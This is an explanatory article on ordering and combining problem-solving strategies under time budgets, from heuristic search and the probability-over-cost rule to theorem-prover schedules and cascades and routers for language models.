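# Combining problem-solving strategies in sequence, under a controller and in parallel, and how time budgets set their order

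## Strategies, time budgets and the three ways of combining them

Combining problem-solving strategies means using more than one on the same problem, in turn or at once, and dividing the available time among them. A strategy here is any procedure that takes some time and has some chance of solving the problem. Someone who has lost their keys and checks their pockets before searching the whole house combines a quick strategy that often fails with a slow one that rarely does. The time budget, which is the time allowed for the whole problem or for one strategy within it, affects which strategies are worth trying. With thirty seconds until the bus leaves, only the pockets are worth checking. With a free afternoon, there is time for both searches, and the person has to decide which to do first and when to give up on it.

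Computer scientists study this choice in algorithms and psychologists study it in people. Both groups take much of their vocabulary from the same theory, which treats problem solving as a kind of search.

### Problem solving as search

In the mid-1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell began programming computers to do tasks that people find hard. *Human Problem Solving* sets out their theory as it stood in 1970, in which a solver represents its task as a "problem space" and solves it inside that space. As Anderson (1993) describes it, the solver begins in an initial state and passes through intermediate states to one that satisfies the goal. Operators are the moves that lead from one state to the next.

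In the eight queens puzzle, for example, the task is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two attack each other. One way to set it up is to start with a queen on a random square in each column. The operator moves one queen within its column, and the goal is any board without an attack. About 17 million boards have one queen in each column, and only 92 of them are solutions.

Checking every state is rarely practical, so solvers rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that point towards the more promising moves. The Logic Theorist, Simon and Newell's early program for proving theorems in symbolic logic, typically searched a tree of about 50 branches for one of its more difficult proofs. A brute-force search would have had to examine so many possibilities that their number would be hundreds or thousands of digits long. However, a heuristic that works well in one problem space can mislead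 in another.

Ohlsson (2012) judges that heuristic search is still central to what psychologists understand about unfamiliar problems, but calls the theory "seriously incomplete" because it doesn't explain where problem spaces and search strategies come from. Research on combining strategies mostly takes a handful of strategies as given and examines how to use them.

### Hill climbing and backtracking

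Hill climbing and backtracking are two of the oldest search strategies, and their faults are nearly opposite. Hill climbing starts from a complete but faulty answer, makes whichever small change improves it most, and repeats. On the queens puzzle, it moves a queen so as to leave the fewest attacks. It stops when no single move helps, which can happen at a local optimum, a board that is better than every board one move away but still wrong. Backtracking builds the answer up piece by piece. It places one queen per column, each on a square that is safe from the queens already placed. When a column has no safe square, it returns to the previous queen, moves it to its next safe square and continues from there. Given enough time, backtracking finds a solution if there is one and otherwise proves that there is none.

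In *Local Search*, a set of university lecture slides, Weld (2019) reports that hill climbing from random starting boards solves the eight queens puzzle 14% of the time, in four steps on average, and otherwise gets stuck after an average of three. If it may also make up to 100 moves that leave the number of attacks unchanged, it succeeds 94% of the time, but successful runs take 21 steps on average and failed runs 64.

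Thorough search also has a drawback, which gets worse as the problem grows. Minton, Johnston and colleagues (1992), in *Minimizing Conflicts*, compared backtracking with hill climbing at NASA while working on scheduling the Hubble Space Telescope. They ran each program 100 times on boards of increasing size, with one queen per row, and stopped any run that had used 100 moves per queen. Standard backtracking finished within that limit in 70% of runs with 100 queens and 13% with 1,000. Hill climbing needed about 50 repairs whether there were ten queens or a million, and it solved the million-queen board in less than four minutes on a workstation of the time. It did so much better than Weld's figures would suggest partly because it started from a nearly correct board. With a million queens, only about 13 were in conflict at the start.

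The same team also tested graph colouring, in which each node of a network must be given one of three colours so that no two connected nodes match. On sparse networks, a simple backtracking method clearly outperformed hill climbing. Minton and colleagues also point out that other researchers had solved large queens boards quickly with a backtracking program that exploited the special structure of the queens problem. Their experiments show that the better strategy depends on the problem, and it may be unclear which strategy suits an unfamiliar problem.

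### How long a strategy takes

Many strategies involve some luck, so the time they need varies from run to run even on the same problem. The full description of this variation is the run-time distribution. Hoos and Stützle (2013), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, work that dates from 1998, define it as

rtd(t) = P(RT ≤ t),

the probability that the run time RT is no longer than t. Plotted against t, it is a curve that starts at zero and rises, and its height at any moment is the chance that the strategy has found a solution by then.

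Without a time limit, the average run time may summarize the curve well enough. With a fixed limit, Hoos and Stützle call the average "basically meaningless", and the height of the curve at the limit matters instead. If an answer gradually loses value, the whole curve matters.

They illustrate the danger of averages with an algorithm whose run time has a mean of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 100 seconds. The time to allow for a 99% chance of success depends on what else is known about the run time. From the mean alone, the safe estimate is 10,000 seconds. Adding the standard deviation lowers it to 1,100. If the run time is known to follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of finishing in the next second doesn't depend on how long the algorithm has already run, 460 seconds is enough.

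The curves of two strategies can also cross. Hoos and Stützle tested two search algorithms on one hard logic puzzle, where the task is to find true or false values for variables that satisfy a long formula. For limits shorter than about 420 steps, the first algorithm was more likely to solve it. But its chance of success levelled off at about 8%, while the other algorithm's kept rising, so which one is better depends on the time limit.

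All this assumes that the solver can detect when it has succeeded. *Las Vegas algorithms*, the kind in Hoos and Stützle's title, meet that condition. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) contrasts them with Monte Carlo algorithms, which also fail with some probability but without any indication. A solver that cannot recognise a failure has no signal to switch to another strategy. A queens board is easy to check by counting attacks, but a medical diagnosis or a legal opinion is much harder to check.

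Running time needs two measures when a solver uses more than one processor. Wall-clock time is the time that passes between the start and the answer. Total work is the computing time added up over all processors, including time spent on results the solver later discards. If four processors run for ten minutes and one of them finds the answer, the wall-clock time is ten minutes and the total work is forty minutes.

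A single processor can run several things "in parallel". *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025) describes dovetailing, in which the processor gives each copy of an algorithm a short turn, one after another. The copies advance together, but each must wait while the others run, so wall-clock time equals total work.

### Sequential, hierarchical and parallel combination

*Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (Liu and Wang, 2026), a position paper on how AI systems should use reasoning time, divides combinations of strategies into three types. It reports no experiments, so the division is best treated as a way to sort designs, and the paper's claims about efficiency need evidence from other sources.

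In a sequential combination, the solver tries strategies one after another until one succeeds or time runs out. Liu and Wang describe an order from less to more demanding strategies, in which the system starts with hill climbing and switches to backtracking or another exhaustive method if it gets trapped in a local optimum. People do something similar. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Cummings-Koether, 2026) followed how a group of participants solved problems over three waves of a study. By the last wave, the dominant pattern was to think first, then search the internet, then ask ChatGPT. Starting with the least demanding strategy seems sensible unless it almost never works, in which case it only delays the others.

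A hierarchical combination adds a controller, or meta-level, that decides which strategy runs and for how long. Unlike a plain sequence, whose order is fixed in advance, a controller can react to what happens during solving. One of Liu and Wang's examples is a rule that switches strategy when the current one has failed too many times. Their example of a whole system is Soar, a general problem-solving architecture that Newell helped to create. Soar starts extra reasoning when its knowledge does not determine what to do next. The time a controller spends deciding comes out of the same budget as the time spent solving.

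In a parallel combination, several strategies, or several runs of one strategy, work at the same time. The simplest version is a race in which the first to succeed supplies the answer and the solver discards the rest. Liu and Wang describe a closer form of cooperation, in which the strategies also share candidate solutions and hints as they run. Their example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that joins a neural network to a search through possible moves. The sections on Soar and AlphaZero discuss whether "hierarchical" fits the first and "parallel" the second.

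The three types overlap. A controller can start several strategies at once, and a sequence with a rule for when to move on already contains a simple controller. People working alone, however, seem not to search in parallel. Simon and Newell reported that nobody in a laboratory had been seen searching separate parts of a problem space at the same time. That evidence is old and comes from well-defined puzzles, but if it holds more widely, parallel combination is mainly available to groups and machines.

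Liu and Wang argue that combining strategies makes progressive reasoning possible, in which a system gets a rough answer quickly and then uses slower strategies while time remains. Mouaddib and Zilberstein had already used the term in *Knowledge-Based Anytime Computation* (1995) for a hierarchy of reasoning units that improves a decision step by step in systems that must act in real time. They wanted the improvement to be predictable as well as gradual, because a system needs to forecast how much better its answer will get to decide sensibly whether to wait.

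Progressive reasoning suits problems where a partial answer is useful. A delivery company can use a mediocre route if the van has to leave now, and a better one if there is time to find it. In the queens puzzle, a board with two queens attacking each other is not a solution, so a sequence of strategies that runs out of time on such a problem may produce no usable answer.

### Three strategies for one problem

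A small example with invented numbers makes these arrangements easier to compare. A solver has three strategies for a problem:

| Strategy | Time for one run | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 minute | 30% |
| B | 5 minutes | 60% |
| C | 30 minutes | 95% |

Each run takes its full time and produces an answer, if any, only at the end. The solver recognises a success at once, as it would with a queens board, but has no early sign of failure, so it learns that C has failed only after thirty minutes. Each strategy's run-time distribution is therefore a curve with a single step. The curve for A stays at zero until the first minute is over, then jumps to 30% and stays there. Real curves are usually smoother, and the solver has reason to stop a strategy sooner if its curve rises early and then flattens.

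The example also assumes that successes are independent, so B's chance stays at 60% after A fails. This is the most generous of the assumptions. Hoos and Stützle warn against confusing the luck of a run with the difficulty of a problem. They found that the typical number of steps one algorithm needed varied enormously across 100 randomly generated formulas. A 30% success rate measured over many problems could therefore belong to a strategy that always solves the easiest three in ten and never solves the others. In the example, it means a 30% chance on the problem at hand. In practice, a failure by A often suggests that the problem is hard for B too. Minton and colleagues saw this with graph colouring, where sparse networks were much harder than dense ones for both hill climbing and backtracking.

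## Ordering strategies by chance of success per unit of cost

A solver can try the strategies A, B and C in six different orders. All six have the same chance of success, 98.6%, because the solver fails only if all three strategies fail. The average time, however, varies a lot. If the solver starts with A, it always spends one minute. A fails in 70% of cases, and the solver then spends five minutes on B. Both fail in 28% of cases, which leaves the thirty minutes of C. The average for this order is

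1 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.28 × 30 = 12.9 minutes.

| Order | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12.9 |
| B, A, C | 13.8 |
| B, C, A | 17.0 |
| A, C, B | 22.2 |
| C, A, B | 30.2 |
| C, B, A | 30.3 |

C is the most reliable strategy, but starting with it more than doubles the average time, because the solver then spends thirty minutes on every problem, including those that A would have solved in one minute.

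### The rule and its proof

In 1975, Herbert Simon and Joseph Kadane published a rule for finding the best order. The solver divides each strategy's chance of success, p, by its cost, c, and tries the strategies from the highest p/c to the lowest. The ratio is 0.30 per minute for A, 0.12 for B and about 0.03 for C, so the best order is A, B, C. The cost can be time, money or anything else the solver wants to save, as long as the unit is the same for every strategy.

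The proof compares two neighbours in the order, i and j. Swapping them makes no difference to the strategies that come before. It makes no difference to those that come after either, because the solver reaches them only if both i and j fail, which is equally likely either way. Only the cost of the pair itself can change:

- i first: cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)cⱼ
- j first: cⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)cᵢ

The first line is smaller exactly when pᵢ/cᵢ is larger than pⱼ/cⱼ. Any order that breaks the rule has at least one pair of neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the average. Repeated swaps end in the order that follows the rule, so no other order has a lower average. With A and B at the front, the pair takes an average of 4.5 minutes if A goes first and 5.4 if B does, and this 0.9-minute difference is the gap between the first two rows of the table.

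This rule can put the quickest strategy last. Suppose the solver also has a strategy D that takes half a minute and succeeds 1% of the time. D is the quickest of the four, but its ratio is only 0.02 per minute, lower than C's, so it goes last. Starting with D would raise the average time from 12.9 minutes to about 13.3. In last place it adds less than a second, because the solver rarely gets that far.

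Barnett and Cohen (1983) note in *A Wrinkle on Satisficing Search Problems* that each strategy's ratio depends only on that strategy, so a new one can be inserted into the existing order without rearranging the rest. When a run takes longer if it fails than if it succeeds, as is often the case, they set the cost in the ratio to the average over both outcomes, weighted by how likely each is.

According to *Pandora's Regret* (Flores, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), David Blackwell had found a similar rule by 1964, the best policy for finding a hidden object. The keys in the earlier example can be in only one place, so the chances of finding them in each place are mutually exclusive instead of independent. *Optimal Detection Search* (Kadane and Simon, 1975) proves a single theorem that covers both cases.

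*Discrete Sequential Search* (Black, 1965) allows for searches that overlook the object. The best policy is always to search the place with the highest chance of success per unit of cost, given the failures so far. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the keys are in a bag and a 40% chance that they are elsewhere in the house. Checking the bag takes one minute, searching the house takes five, and either search misses the keys one time in four when they are there. Calculated before any search, the chance of finding the keys per minute is 0.45 for the first look in the bag, about 0.11 for the second, and 0.06 for the first search of the house. The best policy is therefore to check the bag twice before searching the house.

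A similar rule applies to tests that an item must pass one after another, because a rejection ends the testing just as a success ends the search for a solution. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove that the best order starts with the test that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of rejection.

### Preparation and clean-up

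Sometimes a solver cannot choose the order freely. Simon and Kadane's example was a treasure hunt, which Geiger and Barnett (1991) retell and extend in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*. Chests may lie at several sites and at unknown depths, and the digger must remove each layer of earth to reach the next. An unpromising top layer may therefore be worth digging to reach a better one below.

In one of Geiger and Barnett's cases, the top layer of a site costs 10 to dig and yields treasure 10% of the time. A second site also costs 10 but yields treasure 20% of the time, so it ranks higher if only the first site's top layer is counted. The first site has another layer below, which costs 1 to dig and yields treasure 80% of the time. There is an 80% chance that the top layer is empty but digging can continue to this lower layer, so the two layers together cost 10.8 on average and succeed 74%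 of the time. Their chance of success per unit of cost is 0.069, against 0.02 for the second site. Geiger and Barnett's method merges a promising layer with the one above it and ranks the merged item by this ratio. The same reasoning applies to a strategy with a slow preparation step, such as translating a problem into a form that a fast program can read.

The best order is harder to find when strategies change the problem and the solver must undo those changes before trying another, a case Barnett and Cohen consider. Suppose a failed run of A takes two minutes to undo. If A and B are the only strategies, B should now go first, with an average of 5.4 minutes against 5.9, because the solver doesn't need to undo A's changes when nothing follows it. If C is also available, the solver has to clean up after A whether it runs first or second, and A, B, C is again the best order by a small margin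 (14.30 minutes against 14.36 for B, A, C). Adding C reverses the order of A and B, which can't happen under the simple rule. Barnett and Cohen give an algorithm that finds the best order in about the time it takes to sort the strategies.

Some failures cannot be undone. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) analyses AI agents that can change files and databases, where a wrong action may make the goal unreachable. In such cases the order of strategies affects the chance of success as well as the cost, so a low-cost but destructive strategy may be a bad one to try first.

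### Answers that differ in quality

So far, answers have been either right or wrong, but some, such as delivery routes, vary in quality. A solver that already has one must decide whether looking for a better one is worth the effort. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general version of this problem. Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward, and she knows how likely each possible reward is. Opening a box has a cost. She can stop whenever she likes, and she keeps only the best reward. For a problem solver, the boxes are strategies and the rewards are answers of different quality, measured in the same units as the cost.

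Weitzman gives each box a reservation value z (the original term is "reservation price"). Suppose Pandora already holds a reward worth z. Opening the box helps only if its reward x is larger. The reservation value is the level at which the average gain exactly equals the cost of opening:

c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where E stands for the average over the possible rewards. The best policy is to open the box with the highest reservation value next, and to stop once the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

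In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Without the development delays and interest rate that Weitzman includes, alpha's reservation value is 70 and omega's is 140, so the company should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper and saves more on average. Starting with omega yields 78 on average, against 75 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the company never has to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. With the delays and interest included, starting with omega still yields more, 56.3 against 55.9.

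Alpha's poor outcome of 55 does not affect its reservation value, because it is below 70. Weitzman concludes that it is worth trying risky options with a high possible reward early, since one of them may end the search.

Simon and Kadane's rule is a special case of Weitzman's. If a strategy costs c and finds an answer worth R with probability p, and otherwise finds nothing, its reservation value is R − c/p. When every strategy would find an equally good answer, ranking by this value is the same as ranking by p/c. Under Weitzman's rule, the solver also gives up when no remaining strategy has a positive reservation value. If solving the problem is worth only 20 minutes of the solver's time, A and B have positive reservation values but C's is about −12, so the solver should try A and B and then stop.

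The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the company in the example could afford only one project, alpha would be the right choice. A hard deadline can overturn the probability-over-cost rule in a similar way. Weitzman also assumes that Pandora must open a box before taking what is inside. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption in a system that decides which AI model should answer a question. Opening a box there means paying for a more accurate prediction of how well a model will do, but the system can also choose a model without buying that prediction. Finding the best policy for this variant is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. The paper uses a simpler policy that holds one model back as an unopened option. This policy chose models as well as a system that bought every prediction, and it bought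 far fewer.

### Strategies that fail on the same problems

The rule assumes that one strategy's failure doesn't change the next one's chance of success. Suppose the solver has a near-copy of A, which takes one minute and succeeds 25% of the time, but only on problems that A also solves. Its ratio of 0.25 would put it second, ahead of B, where it would solve nothing and add 0.7 minutes to the average time. The solver needs the copy's success rate on the problems that A fails to solve.

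One way to choose an order is to record which strategies solved which past problems, then find the order that would have solved them fastest. If every strategy takes one step, this is the min-sum set cover problem, which Feige, Lovász and Tetali (2002) studied in *Approximating Min-sum Set Cover*. Each strategy corresponds to the set of problems it solves, and the aim is to minimize the sum, over all problems, of the time until the first strategy that solves each one. The greedy method always chooses the strategy that solves the most remaining problems.

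The greedy method is sensible but not always best. Feige and colleagues give an example that translates into eight problems and five strategies. One strategy solves four of the problems. Each of the others solves one of those four and one more that no other strategy solves. Starting with the first strategy gives the smallest total wait, 18 steps. Adding three unrelated problems, each with its own strategy, changes the best order for the original eight. Starting with the first strategy now gives a total of 39 steps, but leaving it out and starting with the other four gives 38.

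Feige and colleagues use a picture to prove that the greedy total is never more than four times the best possible total. Suppose R problems are unsolved before some step of the greedy order and the step solves X of them. All R problems wait through that step, so the greedy total is the sum of R over all steps. Feige and colleagues divide each step's R equally among the X problems solved in it, then draw one column of height R/X for each of those problems. The total area of the columns is the greedy total.

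The best order can be drawn in the same way, with each column as high as the problem's waiting time and the columns sorted from short to tall. If the greedy picture is shrunk to half its height and half its width and pushed against the right-hand edge of this one, it fits inside. No strategy could have solved more than X of the R problems, or the greedy method would have chosen it. After R/(2X) steps, the best order has therefore solved at most half of them, and the rest have columns at least as tall as the shrunken ones. The shrunken picture has a quarter of the greedy picture's area, so the best total is at least a quarter of the greedy total.

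Feige and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a factor below four unless P = NP. According to *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems* (2020), greedy ordering's guarantee of four also holds when strategies have different costs. The best known guarantee is slightly weaker if a problem counts as solved only after several strategies have succeeded on it, for instance because the solver wants a second opinion. Bhangale and Zhang (2026) lowered the factor for that case from 4.642 to 4.509 in *A 4.509-Approximation Algorithm for Generalized Min Sum Set Cover*.

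### Greedy schedules in solver competitions

Real strategies take different times on different problems, and a solver can pause one and return to it later. *Combining Multiple Heuristics Online* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) extends the greedy method to this case. The algorithm considers every strategy with every amount of extra running time, picks the combination that solves the most unsolved problems per second, removes those problems and repeats. A strategy can appear several times in the schedule, with a longer run each time. The resulting schedule again takes at most four times as long as the best possible one. Min-sum set cover is the special case in which each strategy solves a problem in one step or never, so guaranteeing a better factor is again NP-hard.

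Streeter and colleagues tested this on the recorded results of a 2006 competition for planning programs, which search for the shortest plan that reaches a goal. Six planners had attempted 240 problems with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, and 110 of the problems were solved by at least one planner. They built a schedule from the recorded times and calculated how it would have done on those 110.

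| Planner or schedule | Average time (seconds) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy schedule | 358 | 98 |
| Greedy schedule, on problems left out when building it | 407 | 97 |
| SATPLAN (fastest single planner) | 507 | 83 |
| Maxplan (most problems solved by a single planner) | 641 | 88 |
| All six planners with equal shares of the processor | 1,244 | 89 |

The averages count an unsolved problem as 30 minutes, so they understate the true times. The second row is the fairest test of the greedy schedule, because the first row uses the same problems the schedule was built from. In the second row, the schedule was about 1.25 times as fast as SATPLAN and solved 14 more problems. Running the planners with equal shares of the processor solved one more problem than the best single planner, but took more than twice as long as SATPLAN on average, because each planner got only a sixth of the processor.

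Pausing a planner means keeping its work in memory. Streeter and colleagues also tried a schedule that discards this work and restarts the planner when it returns to it. This schedule solved 95 left-out problems, but its average time of 586 seconds was longer than SATPLAN's. Part of the pausing schedule's advantage therefore comes from being able to resume planners.

The factor of four is a worst case, and the greedy schedule can come much closer to the best. With a few strategies, the best schedule can be calculated exactly. Streeter and colleagues did this for two programs from a 2005 competition on logic puzzles and found that the best schedule was about 0.1% faster than the greedy one. The greedy schedule took 1,173 seconds, equal shares took 1,325, and the faster program alone took 2,026. Equal shares also did better with two programs than with six. Across four competitions, the gain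 over the best single program ranged from none to a factor of 7.7, with the largest gain in theorem proving.

### When the chances are only estimates

In practice, a solver has to estimate its strategies' chances of success from past attempts. Orponen and Greiner (1990), in *On the Sample Complexity of Finding Good Search Strategies*, show that small errors in these estimates can drastically change the best order but have only a small effect on its cost. If two strategies have nearly equal ratios of chance to cost, a small error can swap them, but the expected cost is nearly the same whichever goes first.

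Larger errors can matter more. In the example with A, B and C, the solver would start with B only if it estimated A's chance of success at below 12% instead of 30%, and this mistake would add 0.9 minutes to the average time. It would try C before B only if it estimated B's chance at below about 16% instead of 60%, which would raise the average from 12.9 minutes to 22.2.

Orponen and Greiner also calculate how many trials of each strategy are enough. With n strategies that together cost C, a solver that wants to be within ε of the lowest average cost, with a confidence of 1 − δ, needs at most

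2(nC/ε)² ln(2n/δ)

trials of each. For A, B and C, with a tolerance of five minutes and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 4,500 trials. A tolerance of one minute requires 25 times as many. The formula has to cover every possible set of chances, and the wide gaps between the ratios of A, B and C suggest that far fewer trials would do here.

Flores and colleagues argue that in medical diagnosis, too, the most important errors are those that reverse a ranking. When a doctor tests for one condition after another, every wrong condition tested before the right one adds to the cost. Two forecasts can give the true condition the same probability but lead to very different costs if one of them ranks several wrong conditions above it. Flores and colleagues built a score for forecasts from this search cost. Across 597 medical image classifiers, it predicted the cost of diagnosis better than standard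 measures such as accuracy.

When a solver builds a whole schedule from estimates, the schedule may also fit past problems too closely. This concerns developers of automatic theorem provers, which usually work through a long schedule of strategies. *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction* (2024) collects more than 1,000 strategies for one prover and builds greedy schedules from them, with adjustments meant to make the schedules work better on new problems.

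*A Higher-Order Vampire (Short Paper)* (2024) describes a schedule for the theorem prover Vampire based on estimated chances of success. Small changes can greatly affect how long a strategy takes, so a single recorded time is a poor guide. The developers instead estimated each strategy's chance of solving each problem, and used the greedy method to maximise the expected number of solutions. They assumed that strategies succeed independently on a given problem, which is a weaker assumption than independence across all problems. With a limit of one second per problem, the new schedule solved about 90 more problems than the old kind on a standard collection and 426 more on a second collection. On the second collection, its advantage shrank to 31 problems at 30 seconds and vanished at around 300 seconds, after which the old kind did slightly better.

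## Cascades: trying a cheap language model before a costly one

A theorem prover's schedule can stop at the first success because software can check a finished proof. Language models, programs that answer questions in ordinary text, provide no such check, and their wrong answers often read as well as their right ones. A system that tries a cheap model before a costly one therefore needs another way to decide whether the cheap model's answer is good enough.

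In a cascade, the cheap model answers the question first. A check then scores the answer, usually between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise it discards the answer and calls the next model. The system returns the last model's answer without checking it.

Earlier cascades in machine learning handled tasks with a fixed set of labels. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) applied cascades to commercial language models, whose prices varied so much that each input token (a word or piece of a word) cost 150 times as much with GPT-4 as with the small model GPT-J. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer was right. A search program then picked the models, and the thresholds for accepting an answer, that gave the highest accuracy within a budget.

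One task was to tell from financial headlines which way the gold price was moving. With a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost, the program chose to try GPT-J first, then AI21's J1-L, then GPT-4. The cascade accepted GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96 and J1-L's if it scored above 0.37. The second threshold is probably lower partly because rejecting J1-L's answer means paying for GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5 points more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because the cheaper models sometimes got headlines right that GPT-4 got wrong.

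The cascade matched the best single model's accuracy at 98% lower cost on this task, 73% lower on a legal task and 59% lower on reading comprehension. The method needs labelled examples that resemble the questions the cascade will later answer.

### Ways to check an answer

| Check | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Trained scorer | A small model learns from past answers which ones tend to be right | Needs labelled examples |
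| Token probabilities | The system measures how certain the model was of each word it wrote | Some providers don't reveal them |
| Agreement | The system collects several answers and accepts if they match | Multiplies the cost of the first stage |
| Stated confidence | The model adds a number to its answer | Some models give nearly the same number every time |
| Internal probe | A simple classifier reads the model's internal activations before it starts writing | Needs access to the inside of the model |

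A useful check must separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the check scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compares five checks based on token probabilities and four trained scorers on five benchmarks. A plain average of the model's certainty across its tokens gave the largest gain on two benchmarks. A scorer trained to predict whether the next model would do better than the current one did best on the other three.

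Agreement is easy to check when answers are short, such as a number. For longer text, *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) compares the meaning of the answers instead of their wording. Generating repeated answers can be expensive. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement and internal probes as ways to choose among five model configurations on a set of competition maths problems. Agreement cost $78 and reached 92.4% accuracy, while the probes cost about $13 and reached 92.1%. The setup made agreement especially expensive because it required five answers from every configuration before choosing one.

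When Lugoloobi and colleagues let the model GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer, its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe became worse at predicting the model's failures, and its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

Choosing the threshold is a separate problem, because a score of 0.9 may not mean the answer is right 90% of the time. In *Conformal Cascade* (2026), the user chooses an acceptable error rate instead of a threshold. The method uses past questions to find which candidate answers are plausible at that rate. It accepts the answer if only one is plausible and calls the next model if several are.

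### When two stages cost less than one

Suppose the cheap model costs c₁ per question, the large model costs c₂, and the check accepts a share a of the cheap model's answers. The cascade always pays for the cheap model and pays for the large one only after a rejection, so its average cost is

c₁ + (1 − a)c₂.

This is less than c₂, the cost of calling the large model at once, when

a > c₁/c₂.

A cascade lowers the expected cost when the share of the cheap model's answers it accepts exceeds c₁/c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and large models. This is the probability-over-cost rule for two strategies when the second always succeeds. If checking an answer costs k, the share must exceed (c₁ + k)/c₂. With a free check and a large model that costs 20 times as much as the cheap one, the cascade breaks even when it accepts 5% of answers.

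But the calculation assumes that accepted answers are right. An example with invented numbers shows what happens when some are wrong. On 1,000 questions, the cheap model costs $1 in total and gets 700 right. The large model costs $20 and gets 950 right, including those 700, so the large model solves 250 of the 300 questions that the cheap model gets wrong.

| Arrangement | Answers accepted | Cost | Right answers |
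|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | – | $20.00 | 950 |
| Perfect check | 700 | $7.00 | 950 |
| Careful check (accepts 90% of right answers, 20% of wrong ones) | 690 | $7.20 | 900 |
| Lax check (accepts 95% of right answers, 50% of wrong ones) | 815 | $4.70 | 825 |

The careful check accepts 630 right answers and 60 wrong ones. The other 310 questions go to the large model, which adds 0.31 × $20 = $6.20 to the cost. The large model solves the 70 of these that the cheap model had already got right, and 200 of the remaining 240. The lax check costs even less, but only because it lets more wrong answers through.

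Compared with the large model alone, the careful check saves $12.80 and loses 50 right answers. The cascade is therefore worthwhile only if each lost answer costs less than about 26 cents. For the lax check, the limit is about 12 cents. In general, if e is the share of right answers lost and L is the cost of losing one, the cascade wins when

ac₂ − c₁ > eL.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found in tests that, ignoring delay, calling the large model directly generally beat a cascade once a mistake cost more than 10 cents. In many uses of language models, mistakes cost far more than that.

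The example also shows that the large model does worse inside a cascade than its overall accuracy suggests. It gets 95% of all questions right but only 87% of those it receives, because the check passes it the harder ones. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) measured this effect on 1,319 school maths problems. Its cascade started with GPT-6 Luna, checked each answer with a second call to the same model, and passed the problem to GPT-6.1 Sol if the check rejected the answer. Sol got 97.9% of all the problems right but only 94.1% of those that the check rejected.

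The cascade still matched the large model, with 97.95% correct against 97.88%, and cost 2.19 times less. Without counting the checks, it would have appeared to cost 2.70 times less.

Another test in the same paper used small open models. One check accepted only answers with a model confidence of at least 90 out of 100, yet 81% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A program that compared answers with the source text accepted only 27% of them, but all of those were right. This kind of check requires a source text.

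### Routing: choosing a model before any answer exists

A router picks one model before any model has answered the question. The user pays for only one answer and never waits for a failed first attempt. However, the router has to estimate difficulty from the question alone, while a cascade can also use the cheap model's answer.

Elbakoury and colleagues compare costs for an imagined service with three models and two million questions a month. Sending every question to the largest model costs $30,000. A router that leaves 90% of questions to the smallest model costs $2,772, including its own running costs. A cascade that ends with the same split costs $3,066, because failed attempts also cost money. The cascade's checks are nearly free in this calculation. If each check cost as much as a call to the middle model, the cascade's total would be $16,200.

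These calculations assume that the router can tell which questions are easy. When Elbakoury and colleagues trained a router and tested it on 2,500 new questions, it got 96.28% right, compared with 96.32% for a random mix of models at the same cost. Lugoloobi and colleagues had more success with their probes, which can route questions because they are applied to the model before it answers. On the competition maths problems, their router matched the 92% scored by the best configuration, GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, at about 70% lower cost. But the same model at its medium setting reached 91.4% for even less than the router, so most of the saving was available without any routing.

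*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) works out mathematically when each arrangement is best for a company that offers a standard model and a slower, more accurate reasoning model. The user, rather than an automatic check, notices a failure and either tries again or gives up. Every attempt costs the company money and takes the user's time. The company also incurs a penalty if the user gives up, since that user may cancel a subscription.

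The best policy depends on whether an attempt is worth the user's wait and on the company's cost per success. An attempt is worth the wait if the value of a solution times the model's chance of success exceeds the user's loss from the delay. The cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success.

| Models worth the user's wait | Best policy for the company |
|---|---|
| Both | Use only the model with the lower cost per success |
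| Neither | Use only the standard model if the penalty is small, otherwise only the reasoning model |
| Only the reasoning model | Start with the standard model and sometimes escalate, if the standard model has the lower cost per success and the penalty is large. Otherwise use one model |
| Only the standard model | Use only the standard model if its cost per success is below both the reasoning model's and the penalty |

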